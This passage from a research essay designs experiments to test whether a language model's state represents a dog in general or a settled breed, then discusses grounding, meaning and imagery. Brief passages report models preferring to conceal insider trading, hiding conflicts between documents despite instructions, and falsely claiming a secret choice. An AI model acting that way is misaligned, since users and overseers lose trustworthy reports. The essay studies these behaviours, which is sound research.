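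| Accepts claims true only of one breed | 5% | 92% | 11% | 90% |

The questions work, because the model reliably reports a settled breed in both the stated and the private-note conditions. In the silent-choice condition, the model seldom says that the breed is open, yet its forks agree only 40% of the time. Its reply seems to depend on the instruction to choose rather than on a choice it has made. The experimenter should therefore be cautious about the 86% in the open condition too, since that reply might depend only on whether the text names a breed.

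The other rows rule out a fixed labrador in the state that the model reports faithfully, because agreement would then be near 0.98, as in the stated condition. A default labrador that guides the model's answers is also unlikely, because the favourite breed changes with the wording and the model accepts only 5% of the claims about labradors.

These results don't rule out a weighted set of breeds. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would produce the agreement of 0.38, and no breed has enough weight for its distinctive features to be acceptable. The drop to 0.29 is evidence against the model reading its answers directly from those weights, but a new wording could change how the model turns the same weights into words.

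A further check compares answers about different properties. Suppose that the model calls 2% of stated labradors, 1% of beagles and 97% of poodles curly-coated. With the weights above, it should call the unspecified dog curly-coated this often when it has to choose:

$$0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.97 = 0.207$$

If the model says "curly" only 2% of the time, it would be hard to explain both answers with one weighted set of breeds. A rate of 19% would fit the weighted set, but it would also fit general content, because the model could learn roughly the same odds for coats from text about dogs without representing any breed in its state.

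The results indicate that no single breed governs this model's answers. They fit equally well whether the model represents a dog in general or a weighted set of breeds, and they don't rule out that it represents nothing about dogs. The model could also have a very weak default breed that it drops as soon as anyone asks about the breed.

### Separating the remaining descriptions

To separate these, the experimenter has to change the saved state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes such a change. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers estimated the direction in the activations that tends to make the model say that word now or later. They asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. When they swapped the strengths of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, the model named rugby instead of soccer.

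Their swap covered every position, including the one just before the answer, so it shows what the answer depends on but not when the model first represented the sport. In the dog test, the experimenter would change only the positions before the fork and leave the question unchanged.

Removing a breed is more informative than adding one, because removal should change nothing if the breed isn't there. Adding a breed would prove little, because a model could respond to an added labrador even if its state had contained no breed. In another experiment from the same study, the researchers added a "lightning" direction while the model read the user's message, and the model later reported detecting lightning.

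The experimenter first estimates a direction for each breed from the stated scenes, then subtracts the part that all the breeds share, so that removing "labrador" doesn't also remove part of "dog". The descriptions then predict different results.

| Description | Remove the labrador direction | Remove the other breeds' directions | Remove the part that all breeds share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instance | Answers and story details lose their labrador features | Little change | Labrador features still support some conclusions about dogs |
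| General content | Little change | Little change | Conclusions about dogs fail |
| Weighted set | Odds move to the other breeds | Odds move to labradors | The breeds still support some conclusions about dogs |
| Default instance | Guesses about size and coat become less labrador-like | Little change | The default still supports some conclusions about dogs |
| No content about dogs | No consistent effect | No consistent effect | No consistent effect on unfamiliar questions |

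The best evidence for deciding between general content and a weighted set would come from the story's details before any breed appears. If removing the labrador direction makes the model less likely to mention a lake in the next sentence, labradors had some weight in the state and the model was using it. If no breed's direction has such an effect when removed, the weighted set loses its main advantage over general content.

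The test would miss some weighted sets of breeds. As with the invented beagle and poodle vectors, a state that mixes the breeds in exactly the proportions the experimenter used to calculate their shared part is the same list of numbers as "dog" alone, so no change to that list can distinguish the two descriptions. With dozens of breeds, an exact match would be a coincidence, and she can make it less likely by calculating the shared part in several ways.

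In its basic form, the method from the Claude study finds only concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, which excludes many breed names. It also picks out only the part of a representation that the model can put into words. Swapping that part alone put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5%, although the rest made up about 93% of the representation's variation. So the method suits tests of what the model reports, but a breed could still influence a story through the other 93%. The experimenter should therefore also remove directions estimated from the whole activations, and should not treat a failed linear probe as enough to rule out that influence.

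She should read activations only from positions before the breed's name. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes this precaution. The researchers used a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, rather than training a probe. They gave it activations from five stretches of text that ended before the answer. A sixth stretch began at the answer, to check that the language model could find it there. In the dog test, the stated scenes would serve as that check.

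### When the question creates the answer

A question can change what a model represents while it reads. In one experiment from the Claude study, the model read a passage after one of two questions. When asked for the next word, the model correctly supplied an adjective, but the researchers found no sign of the word "adjective" in the activations they examined. When the model was asked for the next word's part of speech, they found "adjective" at three positions in the passage.

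The dog test avoids this by putting every question after the fork. It also keeps breed names out of the open scenes, because the same study found that mentioning a concept could make the model represent it almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it.

These precautions protect the saved state, but the model could still invent a breed while reading the question. The control is to leave the question out of some forks and let the model keep writing. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) generated new continuations from each token of a finished text and looked for the points where the outcomes diverged. In GPT-3.5, a single token sometimes raised the model's confidence in its final answer from low to high. In a dog story, the same method would show whether labradors become likely at the word "lake" or were already likely in the opening line.

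The continuations have to come from ordinary random sampling. If the model always takes the most probable token, every continuation repeats the original ending, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, this repetition is not evidence of an early choice.

### When the model repeats a disclaimer

Training may have taught the model to reply "The text doesn't specify the breed" whenever a text contains no breed name. To test this, the experimenter adds scenes that make the breed clear without naming it, such as one about a show dog whose tight curls are clipped into pompoms. A model that only checks for a breed name will still give that reply, while one that uses the dog's description should not.

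Half of the questions should ask whether the breed is settled and half whether it is still open, so that a tendency to answer "yes" can't produce the result. Wording can also change the size of an effect. In an experiment about concealing insider trading, Shkolnikov varied whether the recipient of a report already knew the truth. This changed Gemma's preference for concealment by 59 percentage points when the questions were framed positively, but by only 8 when they were framed negatively.

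A model's output can describe a detail as unsettled when the model has already settled it, so even an honest-looking disclaimer needs support from the other measures. The model that Assefa and Cho studied could follow one of its two documents without mentioning that they conflicted, even when the prompt asked it to disclose conflicts. The internal signal for disclosing a conflict was weaker than the one for choosing a document, appeared in later layers and was harder to steer.

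### When a default looks like a choice

A strong tendency to say "labrador" can produce almost the same agreement between forks as a settled labrador, and a low temperature makes this worse. With single-token breed names, a state that gives odds of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1 gives these agreement figures:

| Temperature | Labrador | Beagle | Poodle | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.38 |
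| 0.5 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 81% | 15% | 4% | 0.69 |

Baldelli and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 to imitate normal use. For this test, the experimenter should calculate agreement from the probabilities at a temperature of 1.

Specifying that the dog is a chihuahua is the main control for a default. A labrador that is only a default should give way to the chihuahua, whereas one the model has settled on should conflict with it. The experimenter should also use scenes in which the model's usual breed is unlikely, such as a dog asleep in a handbag. If the model still gives a labrador, context doesn't override that choice. If it changes to a chihuahua, the labrador was at most a default.

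The test can also ask a yes-or-no question about each breed, each in a separate fork of the conversation. In hangman, Baldelli and colleagues counted it as a failure when the model denied every candidate word. For a dog of no particular breed, answering "no" to every breed could be reasonable, so this test needs to score those replies differently.

### When a story leaves the breed out

A story may omit the breed because short stories usually do. The private-note condition measures how often the model omits a breed it has already chosen. Suppose 72% of stories omit the breed in the open condition and 70% omit it when the note specifies a beagle. An omission is then only about 1.03 times (0.72/0.70) as likely when the model has left the breed open as when it has chosen one, so it is almost no evidence that the model left the breed open.

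The experimenter can also test whether other details in the stories reveal a breed. She removes all breed names and asks readers who don't know the condition to guess each dog's breed. If they identify the breed in the private note more often than chance, a settled breed leaves traces in a story even without its name, and she can look for similar traces in the open condition. If they can't, this measure can't detect a settled breed, so finding no traces in the open condition wouldn't show that the breed was left open.

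### Coding generic and specific mentions

A reply can mention a breed without assigning it to the dog in the hall, as in "Beagles follow scents for hours" or "It was no beagle". Counting every breed name as a choice would make the model seem to have settled on a breed even when it had left the breed open. If every true sentence about dogs were counted as a sentence about this dog, the model's general knowledge of dogs would be mistaken for a representation of this dog that leaves its breed open.

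The annotation instructions for *MGen* (2025), a collection of generic sentences, give a usable rule. Annotators label a sentence "generic" if it makes a broad statement about the members of a category, "particular" if it is about specific individuals or events, and "unclear" if they would need more context to decide. A claim about a narrow category, such as red birds with long beaks, still counts as generic. But "German shepherds outside the house are loyal" counts as particular, because it refers to certain German shepherds.

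Coders for this test should label each clause separately, unlike the *MGen* annotators, who label only the first part of a sentence with several parts. In "Dogs need company, and this beagle had none", the *MGen* rule would lose the only information about the individual dog.

The article "a" doesn't show whether a phrase is generic. *Can we Fix the Scope for Coreference?* (2021) criticises the guidelines of OntoNotes, a collection of annotated texts, for treating every phrase that begins with "a" or "an" as generic. Under that rule, "A dog is asleep in the hall" would get the same label as "A dog needs exercise every day." *Specifying Genericity through Inclusiveness and Abstractness Continuous Scales* (2024) notes that all languages have generic phrases but none marks them explicitly. Its researchers asked annotators for ratings on continuous scales and tried the method on 324 sentences.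 Such ratings could help with the clauses that coders mark "unclear".

Coders also have to decide whether a clause asserts anything about the dog. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, studied a similar problem in model-written image captions. A caption that mentions "a bench for people to sit on" doesn't claim that the picture shows people. The paper distinguishes mentions that name something's purpose, describe a picture or other representation, deny that an object is there, or treat its presence as uncertain. The scheme below combines these categories with those of *MGen*.

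| Clause in the reply | Label | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| "The dog was an old beagle" | Particular, asserted | The breed is beagle |
| "It may have been a beagle" | Particular, uncertain | No breed; record beagle as a suggestion |
| "It was no poodle" | Particular, denied | Rules out poodle only |
| "A poster of a spaniel hung above it" | Representation | Nothing about the dog |
| "The basket was made for a terrier" | Purpose | Nothing about the dog |
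| "Beagles follow scents for hours" | Generic | Nothing about the dog |
| "A dog needs exercise every day" | Generic | Nothing about the dog, unless the reply applies it |

Two people should code a sample independently. In the study of captions, two annotators agreed on 91.8% of 250 mentions when deciding whether each was asserted and, if so, true. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.79, and it was 0.90 for the finer categories. These figures don't apply to this test, because Hsu and colleagues had removed generic statements and other awkward cases, which together made up about 45% of the mentions first labelled as not asserted. Fifty clauses for each label would be enough to estimate an agreement rate of 90% to within about 8 points.

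### How many scenes and forks

Running one open scene a thousand times gives a thousand samples from a single state, so learning about "a dog" in general requires many scenes. Different wordings of a question about one scene don't count as separate scenes. Shkolnikov therefore treated each scenario, with all its questions, as one unit and resampled whole units to calculate margins of error.

Several predictions say that something makes no difference, and a large margin of error would make them too easy to pass. Shkolnikov accepted two conditions as equivalent only if the whole 95% interval for the difference lay between −0.05 and 0.05. If the true difference is zero and its standard deviation across scenes is 0.2, the number of scenes that gives a 90% chance of meeting this standard is

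$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 1.645)^2 \times 0.2^2}{0.05^2} \approx 208$$

Using 240 scenes leaves room for some that fail the checks. The standard deviation of 0.2 is a guess. If it is 0.3, the test would need about 470 scenes, so a pilot with 40 scenes should come first.

When the experimenter has to sample answers, 100 forks per scene give a standard error of about 0.025 for an agreement of 0.38, or a margin of roughly 0.05 either way. In the private-note condition, ten notes per scene give 45 pairs of conversations to compare. Continuing a story from every token takes much more computation. With 20 stories of 200 tokens and 30 continuations from each token, the model must generate 120,000 continuations, so this method suits a small subset of the scenes.

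### Results to fix in advance

Without a decision made beforehand, a defender of general content could explain away almost any result. Before collecting data, the experimenter should publish a list of results that count against general content about breed in this model:

- In the open condition, the model accepts claims true only of its favourite breed at least 10 percentage points more often than claims true only of other breeds, and this survives rewording.
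- It treats "The dog, a chihuahua" as a conflict at least 10 points more often than the same sentence with its favourite breed.
- After the chihuahua appears, its estimate of the dog's weight is at least 10% higher than when the scene said "a chihuahua" from the start.
- Removing breed directions before the fork changes the breed odds or the story's details by at least 0.05 more than removing random directions of the same size.
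- The model says that nothing settles the breed equally often, to within 0.05, in open scenes and in scenes that imply a breed.

The thresholds are judgements, and a pilot might justify others. With five chances to fail, one failure could occur by luck, so the smallest of the five p-values should have to be below 0.01, the next below 0.0125, and so on. Shkolnikov used the same correction. Naming a breed on request, agreeing strongly across forks and leaving the breed out of a story should not count either way.

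Passing all five would still not be positive evidence, because an insensitive test would give the same result. The experimenter also has to show that the state contains something about dogs. The model should answer unfamiliar questions that apply to every dog, and removing what the breeds share from the state should damage those answers more than removing a random direction does.

She then has to show that the test would have detected a breed if the state had contained one. She can add a small, known amount of the labrador direction to the open state, such as a tenth of its strength in a scene that names a labrador, and check whether the removal test detects it. If it does, and detects nothing in the unaltered state, any labrador content in that direction is probably weaker than a tenth of what naming the breed produces. Repeating this for the other common breeds would give a limit for each.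 If the test detects a dog in the unaltered state but none of the breeds it was shown to be able to detect, that would support the claim that the state represents a dog in general.

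## Would passing such a test show that a model thinks about dogs?

Suppose a model passes the dog test, including the checks that its state contains something about dogs and that the test would have detected a breed. Someone who concludes that the model is thinking about a dog could mean any of these claims:

- One of the model's states functions as general content. It supports conclusions that hold for every dog, leaves the breed open, and takes on a breed when the text supplies one.
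- That state is really about dogs, the animals, and not just about the word "dog" and the words that usually occur near it.
- The model has an experience of thinking about a dog, as a person may have when picturing one.

Passing the test would directly support only the claim about function. A model could pass a similar test with "A dragon is asleep in the hall" if its answers treated the dragon as having scales but left open whether they are green. Its state would function as general content about dragons, even though it couldn't be connected to real dragons, since there have never been any. So passing the test doesn't by itself show a connection with real dogs. It also doesn't show that the model has experience, because the test measures only the model's answers, its stories and the effects of changing its activations.

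### Can a model's state be about real dogs?

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything apart from what people read into them. A system that knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese can look up characters, but it will find only more characters, never the things they stand for. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that language models face a similar problem, with lists of numbers in place of symbols.

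Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish several things that researchers call "grounding". Relational grounding connects a representation of "dog" with other representations, such as "pet" and "furry", while referential grounding connects it with actual dogs. The dog test mostly measures relational grounding, since it checks whether the model connects "dog" with "mammal" but not with "curly coat". Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that connections between representations aren't enough for reference, because many different networks of representations could be equally coherent, and something else has to tie one of them to the world.

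In a 2026 blog post about the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for a state to refer to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information was useful. The second condition explains how a state can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire isn't a mistake, because nothing selected smoke to indicate fire.

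They think language models can meet both conditions. Text carries information about dogs because people who live with dogs write about them. A model learns from that text much as most people learn about enriched uranium without encountering any. Developers then train chat models to give accurate answers, which favours states that carry information about the world. They argue more tentatively that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough on its own.

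General content seems harder to ground than specific content in one respect. Every real dog that anyone has written about was a beagle, a mongrel or some other specific sort, so the causes of the text are all specific. Why should the state mean "dog" and not a long list such as "labrador or beagle or poodle or mongrel"? One possible answer uses the selection condition. If training favoured the state because it helped with questions about dogs of every sort, including dogs whose breed nobody had mentioned, then its function is to carry information about dogs. The state would then also apply to a breed that doesn't exist yet, which the list would leave out.

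In other respects, general content is easier to ground. People write about dogs far more often than about Affenpinschers, so the training text contains more information about dogs in general than about most breeds. A story about an invented dog also doesn't need to be connected to a real animal, unlike a user's description of her dog Bella.

Even if the state has general content, it might not mean exactly "dog". Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of model states may not match human concepts, because models learn under very different pressures from humans. For example, a state might track animals that people write about as household companions. The experimenter could test for this with questions about pet cats and wild dogs, since such a state would apply to the cats but not to the wild dogs.

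The dog test examines only what a state does now, so it can't establish that the state meets the selection condition. If a computer fault happened to produce an exact copy of a model's weights, the copy would pass every test that the original passed. But on this account its states wouldn't refer to anything, because nothing had selected them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the related objection that grounding may not explain why models succeed, because they might succeed equally well without it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

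The test would count for more on Rhee's (2026) account in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. Rhee points out that nobody can inspect a private link between another person's words and what they refer to. We judge that people are talking about something from how they distinguish cases, accept corrections and carry on a conversation. The dog test checks some of the same abilities, such as whether the model can update when told that the dog is a chihuahua. But Rhee thinks that any reference models have is derivative, because they inherit it through language from people's dealings with the world.

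### Does a model need intentions to mean "a dog"?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain kinds of intention.
2. Language models can't have intentions of those kinds.
3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

To support line 1, they imagine that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes an animal is stuck there. The object is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. They think most people would still call her statement false, so her intention helps determine what "bat" means on this occasion.

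They support line 2 partly on the grounds that models learn to predict tokens, so any beliefs models have would be about tokens. They also say that a model represents "bat" by the same vector whether the word means an animal or sports equipment. This is true only of the vector a transformer starts with. Attention then changes the vector to reflect the surrounding words, as Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*.

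Another of their reasons is that the continuations a model could sample need not have any thought in common, and may even contradict each other. Sita may also choose among several ways of saying something, but all of them express the same thought.

This argument has less force against general content than against specific content. A model might continue "A dog is asleep in the hall" by making the dog a beagle in one run and a poodle in another. These continuations contradict each other, but both are consistent with the original sentence. A novelist who hasn't chosen a breed could also write either one, and her opening sentence would still have a meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument works better for factual questions, such as how to get to a university by train, where the model's answers may not express a single belief.

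General content also requires a less specific intention. Sita can say that a dog is in the hall without having any breed in mind, because she only needs to intend to talk about a dog. But it would be odd for her to say that a bat is stuck in the window if she had no idea which sense of "bat" she meant.

For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, that intention can be implicit. A speaker has it, even without a conscious plan, when a thought with the right content explains what she says. The removal stage of the dog test could provide part of the evidence that a model has such a thought. If removing the part of the model's state that all breeds share damaged its conclusions about dogs, that part would help explain those conclusions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that it represents only patterns among tokens, and the dispute would again be about grounding.

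Grindrod argues that a model's outputs can be meaningful even if its internal states are not, because the words belong to a language that already exists and models can use them without having thoughts of their own. If he is right, a model's sentence "A dog is asleep in the hall" gets its general content from English, so it is no evidence that the model's internal state has general content too.

### Does the model have beliefs about the dog?

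In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider the view that a language model passes on what people have written, as a library or photocopier does, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. They argue that this view can explain why even a new sentence from a model is meaningful. The words in the sentence inherit their meanings from the training text, and the model combines them intelligibly because the training text was intelligible.

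Reference is harder to explain when a model makes up new names for new things. In one example, a model draws a picture with typed characters, names its parts, and then describes the picture using those names. The names seem to refer to the parts, but they can't have inherited this reference from the training text, because the picture didn't exist when people wrote that text.

A dog of no particular breed is an easy case for the library view. "Dog" is an old word with a general meaning, and a model can inherit that meaning without having any beliefs. It is harder for the view to explain a case where the model draws a dog and calls it Biscuit, because the name seems to refer to one new thing.

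Beliefs, desires and intentions would explain the new names. Lederman and Mahowald consider interpretationism, the theory that a system has such attitudes if and only if they explain its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of situations and is easy to use. The theory doesn't require consciousness or a particular internal state for each belief. Lederman and Mahowald don't claim that the theory is true, but they argue that if it is, there is already evidence that language models have attitudes.

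An interpretationist could use the behavioural part of the dog test to support attributing to a model the belief that there is a dog in the hall and no belief about its breed. This attribution predicts less than attributing the belief that the dog is a labrador would, because it doesn't predict which breed the model will name when it has to choose. But it does predict which conclusions the model will draw and how it will respond to "The chihuahua lifted its head".

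The theory still allows people to be wrong about a system's beliefs. A program might only search the text for a breed name and, if it finds none, reply that the text doesn't specify one. That rule would explain the program's behaviour better than a belief would, because the rule would also predict its mistakes.

The removal stage matters less under interpretationism. If general content and a weighted set of breeds led to the same behaviour in every ordinary situation, an interpretationist could say that the model has the same belief in both cases, though there would still be an open question about how the model works.

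### Can a model do what people use mental images for?

In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave language models a task that many psychologists had thought people could do only with mental images. The instructions describe a shape step by step. In one example, you imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella.

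The researchers used 60 sets of instructions, 12 adapted from a 1989 study and 48 new ones that the models couldn't have seen in training. A hundred people each heard recordings of 15 sets and weren't allowed to draw. The models received the instructions as text. The researchers and 376 other people then rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer described the intended shape.

| Who did the task | Mean score |
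|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, with the most reasoning | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, making a picture at each step | 2.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-5, with the least reasoning | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro clearly did better than the people in the study. McCarty and Morales say o3 did too, but its p-value of 0.0067 is above the 0.0028 threshold they set to correct for multiple comparisons.

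A model could solve the umbrella problem without picturing anything. It could work out in words that turning the D puts its flat side at the bottom, that the J then hangs below like a hooked handle, and that a dome with a hooked handle is an umbrella. GPT-5 did better when it had more room to reason, which fits this explanation. Making pictures along the way lowered o3's score, perhaps because image generators often make mistakes when they combine shapes.

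One human participant's result also gives some reason to doubt that the task requires conscious images. This person had the lowest possible score on a questionnaire about the vividness of mental images, yet did better on the task than all but four of the others. They may have used unconscious images, words, or a sense of where things are in space.

McCarty and Morales think their results challenge the idea that the task needs pictures, and they think language alone may be enough. However, the open models they tested, including the text model Qwen 3, all scored below people. The companies behind the best models don't publish enough about how they built them to rule out that training on images helped.

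Finding something like a picture inside a model wouldn't show that the model experiences anything. A drawing program can store a picture of an umbrella and rotate it, but few people would conclude that the program experiences a mental image of the umbrella.

### Do open details count for or against experience?

Imagining something doesn't require filling in every detail. People leave out details as obvious as the colour of a ball and still call their mental images vivid. So if a model's state represents a dog without specifying a breed, that isn't evidence that the model lacks the experience of imagining one.

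Leaving the breed open is not a sign of experience either. The printed sentence "A dog is asleep in the hall" leaves the breed open, and nobody thinks the sentence experiences anything. Open details would be evidence of experience only if they were more likely in systems with experience than in similar systems without it. We know that people have experience and that sentences don't, but we can't infer from either fact how likely open details would be in a language model with or without experience.

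Even a closer match with people might not show that a model thinks about dogs. Suppose a model usually settled the dog's location before its colour, as people seem to do when they imagine a scene. The model could have learned this order from human descriptions, which may mention places before colours. An image model's pictures also seem to take shape in a similar order, although nobody designed that process to imitate imagination.

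### What can a model's own reports show?

Suppose a user types "Think of a dog", and the model replies "I am thinking of a dog, and I have a particular one in mind." If "thinking of a dog" means only that the model's state represents a dog, the first half of the reply may be true even when the state represents no particular dog. The second half would then be false.

The experiments with secret choices suggest that models often make false claims like the one about a particular dog. A model that makes such a claim may still be thinking of a dog, just as a man who lies about having a certain boat in mind may still want a sloop. But the false claim is a reason to trust the model's reports less. Lederman and Mahowald point out that people's invented memories don't show that people lack beliefs and desires. Similarly, an invented secret dog doesn't show that a model has no beliefs about dogs.

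A model's report "I am thinking of a dog" is weak evidence that it is thinking of one, even when the report is true. The user has just mentioned a dog, and in human text people often say they are thinking of what they were asked to think of. A model with no content about dogs could have learned to give the same reply.

A model's failure to say that something is open or uncertain is also weak evidence. In McCarty and Morales' study, people answered with some version of "I don't know" 54 times, while the models never did, even on the hardest items.

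A model's reports are better evidence when they change with the state they describe, as Claude's report of lightning did in the experiment with the added direction. An experimenter could also remove the part of the state that all breeds share and see whether the model stops saying that it is thinking of a dog. She would have to check that the model isn't just rereading the word "dog" in the user's message.

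This method can test a model's report about what a state represents, but it can't yet test the report "I experience a dog in my mind's eye". Researchers can add or remove a representation of a dog, but they don't know which change to a model's activations, if any, would add or remove an experience. If the model stopped making the report after a change, this would show that the change affected what the model says about experience, but not that the model had ever had an experience.
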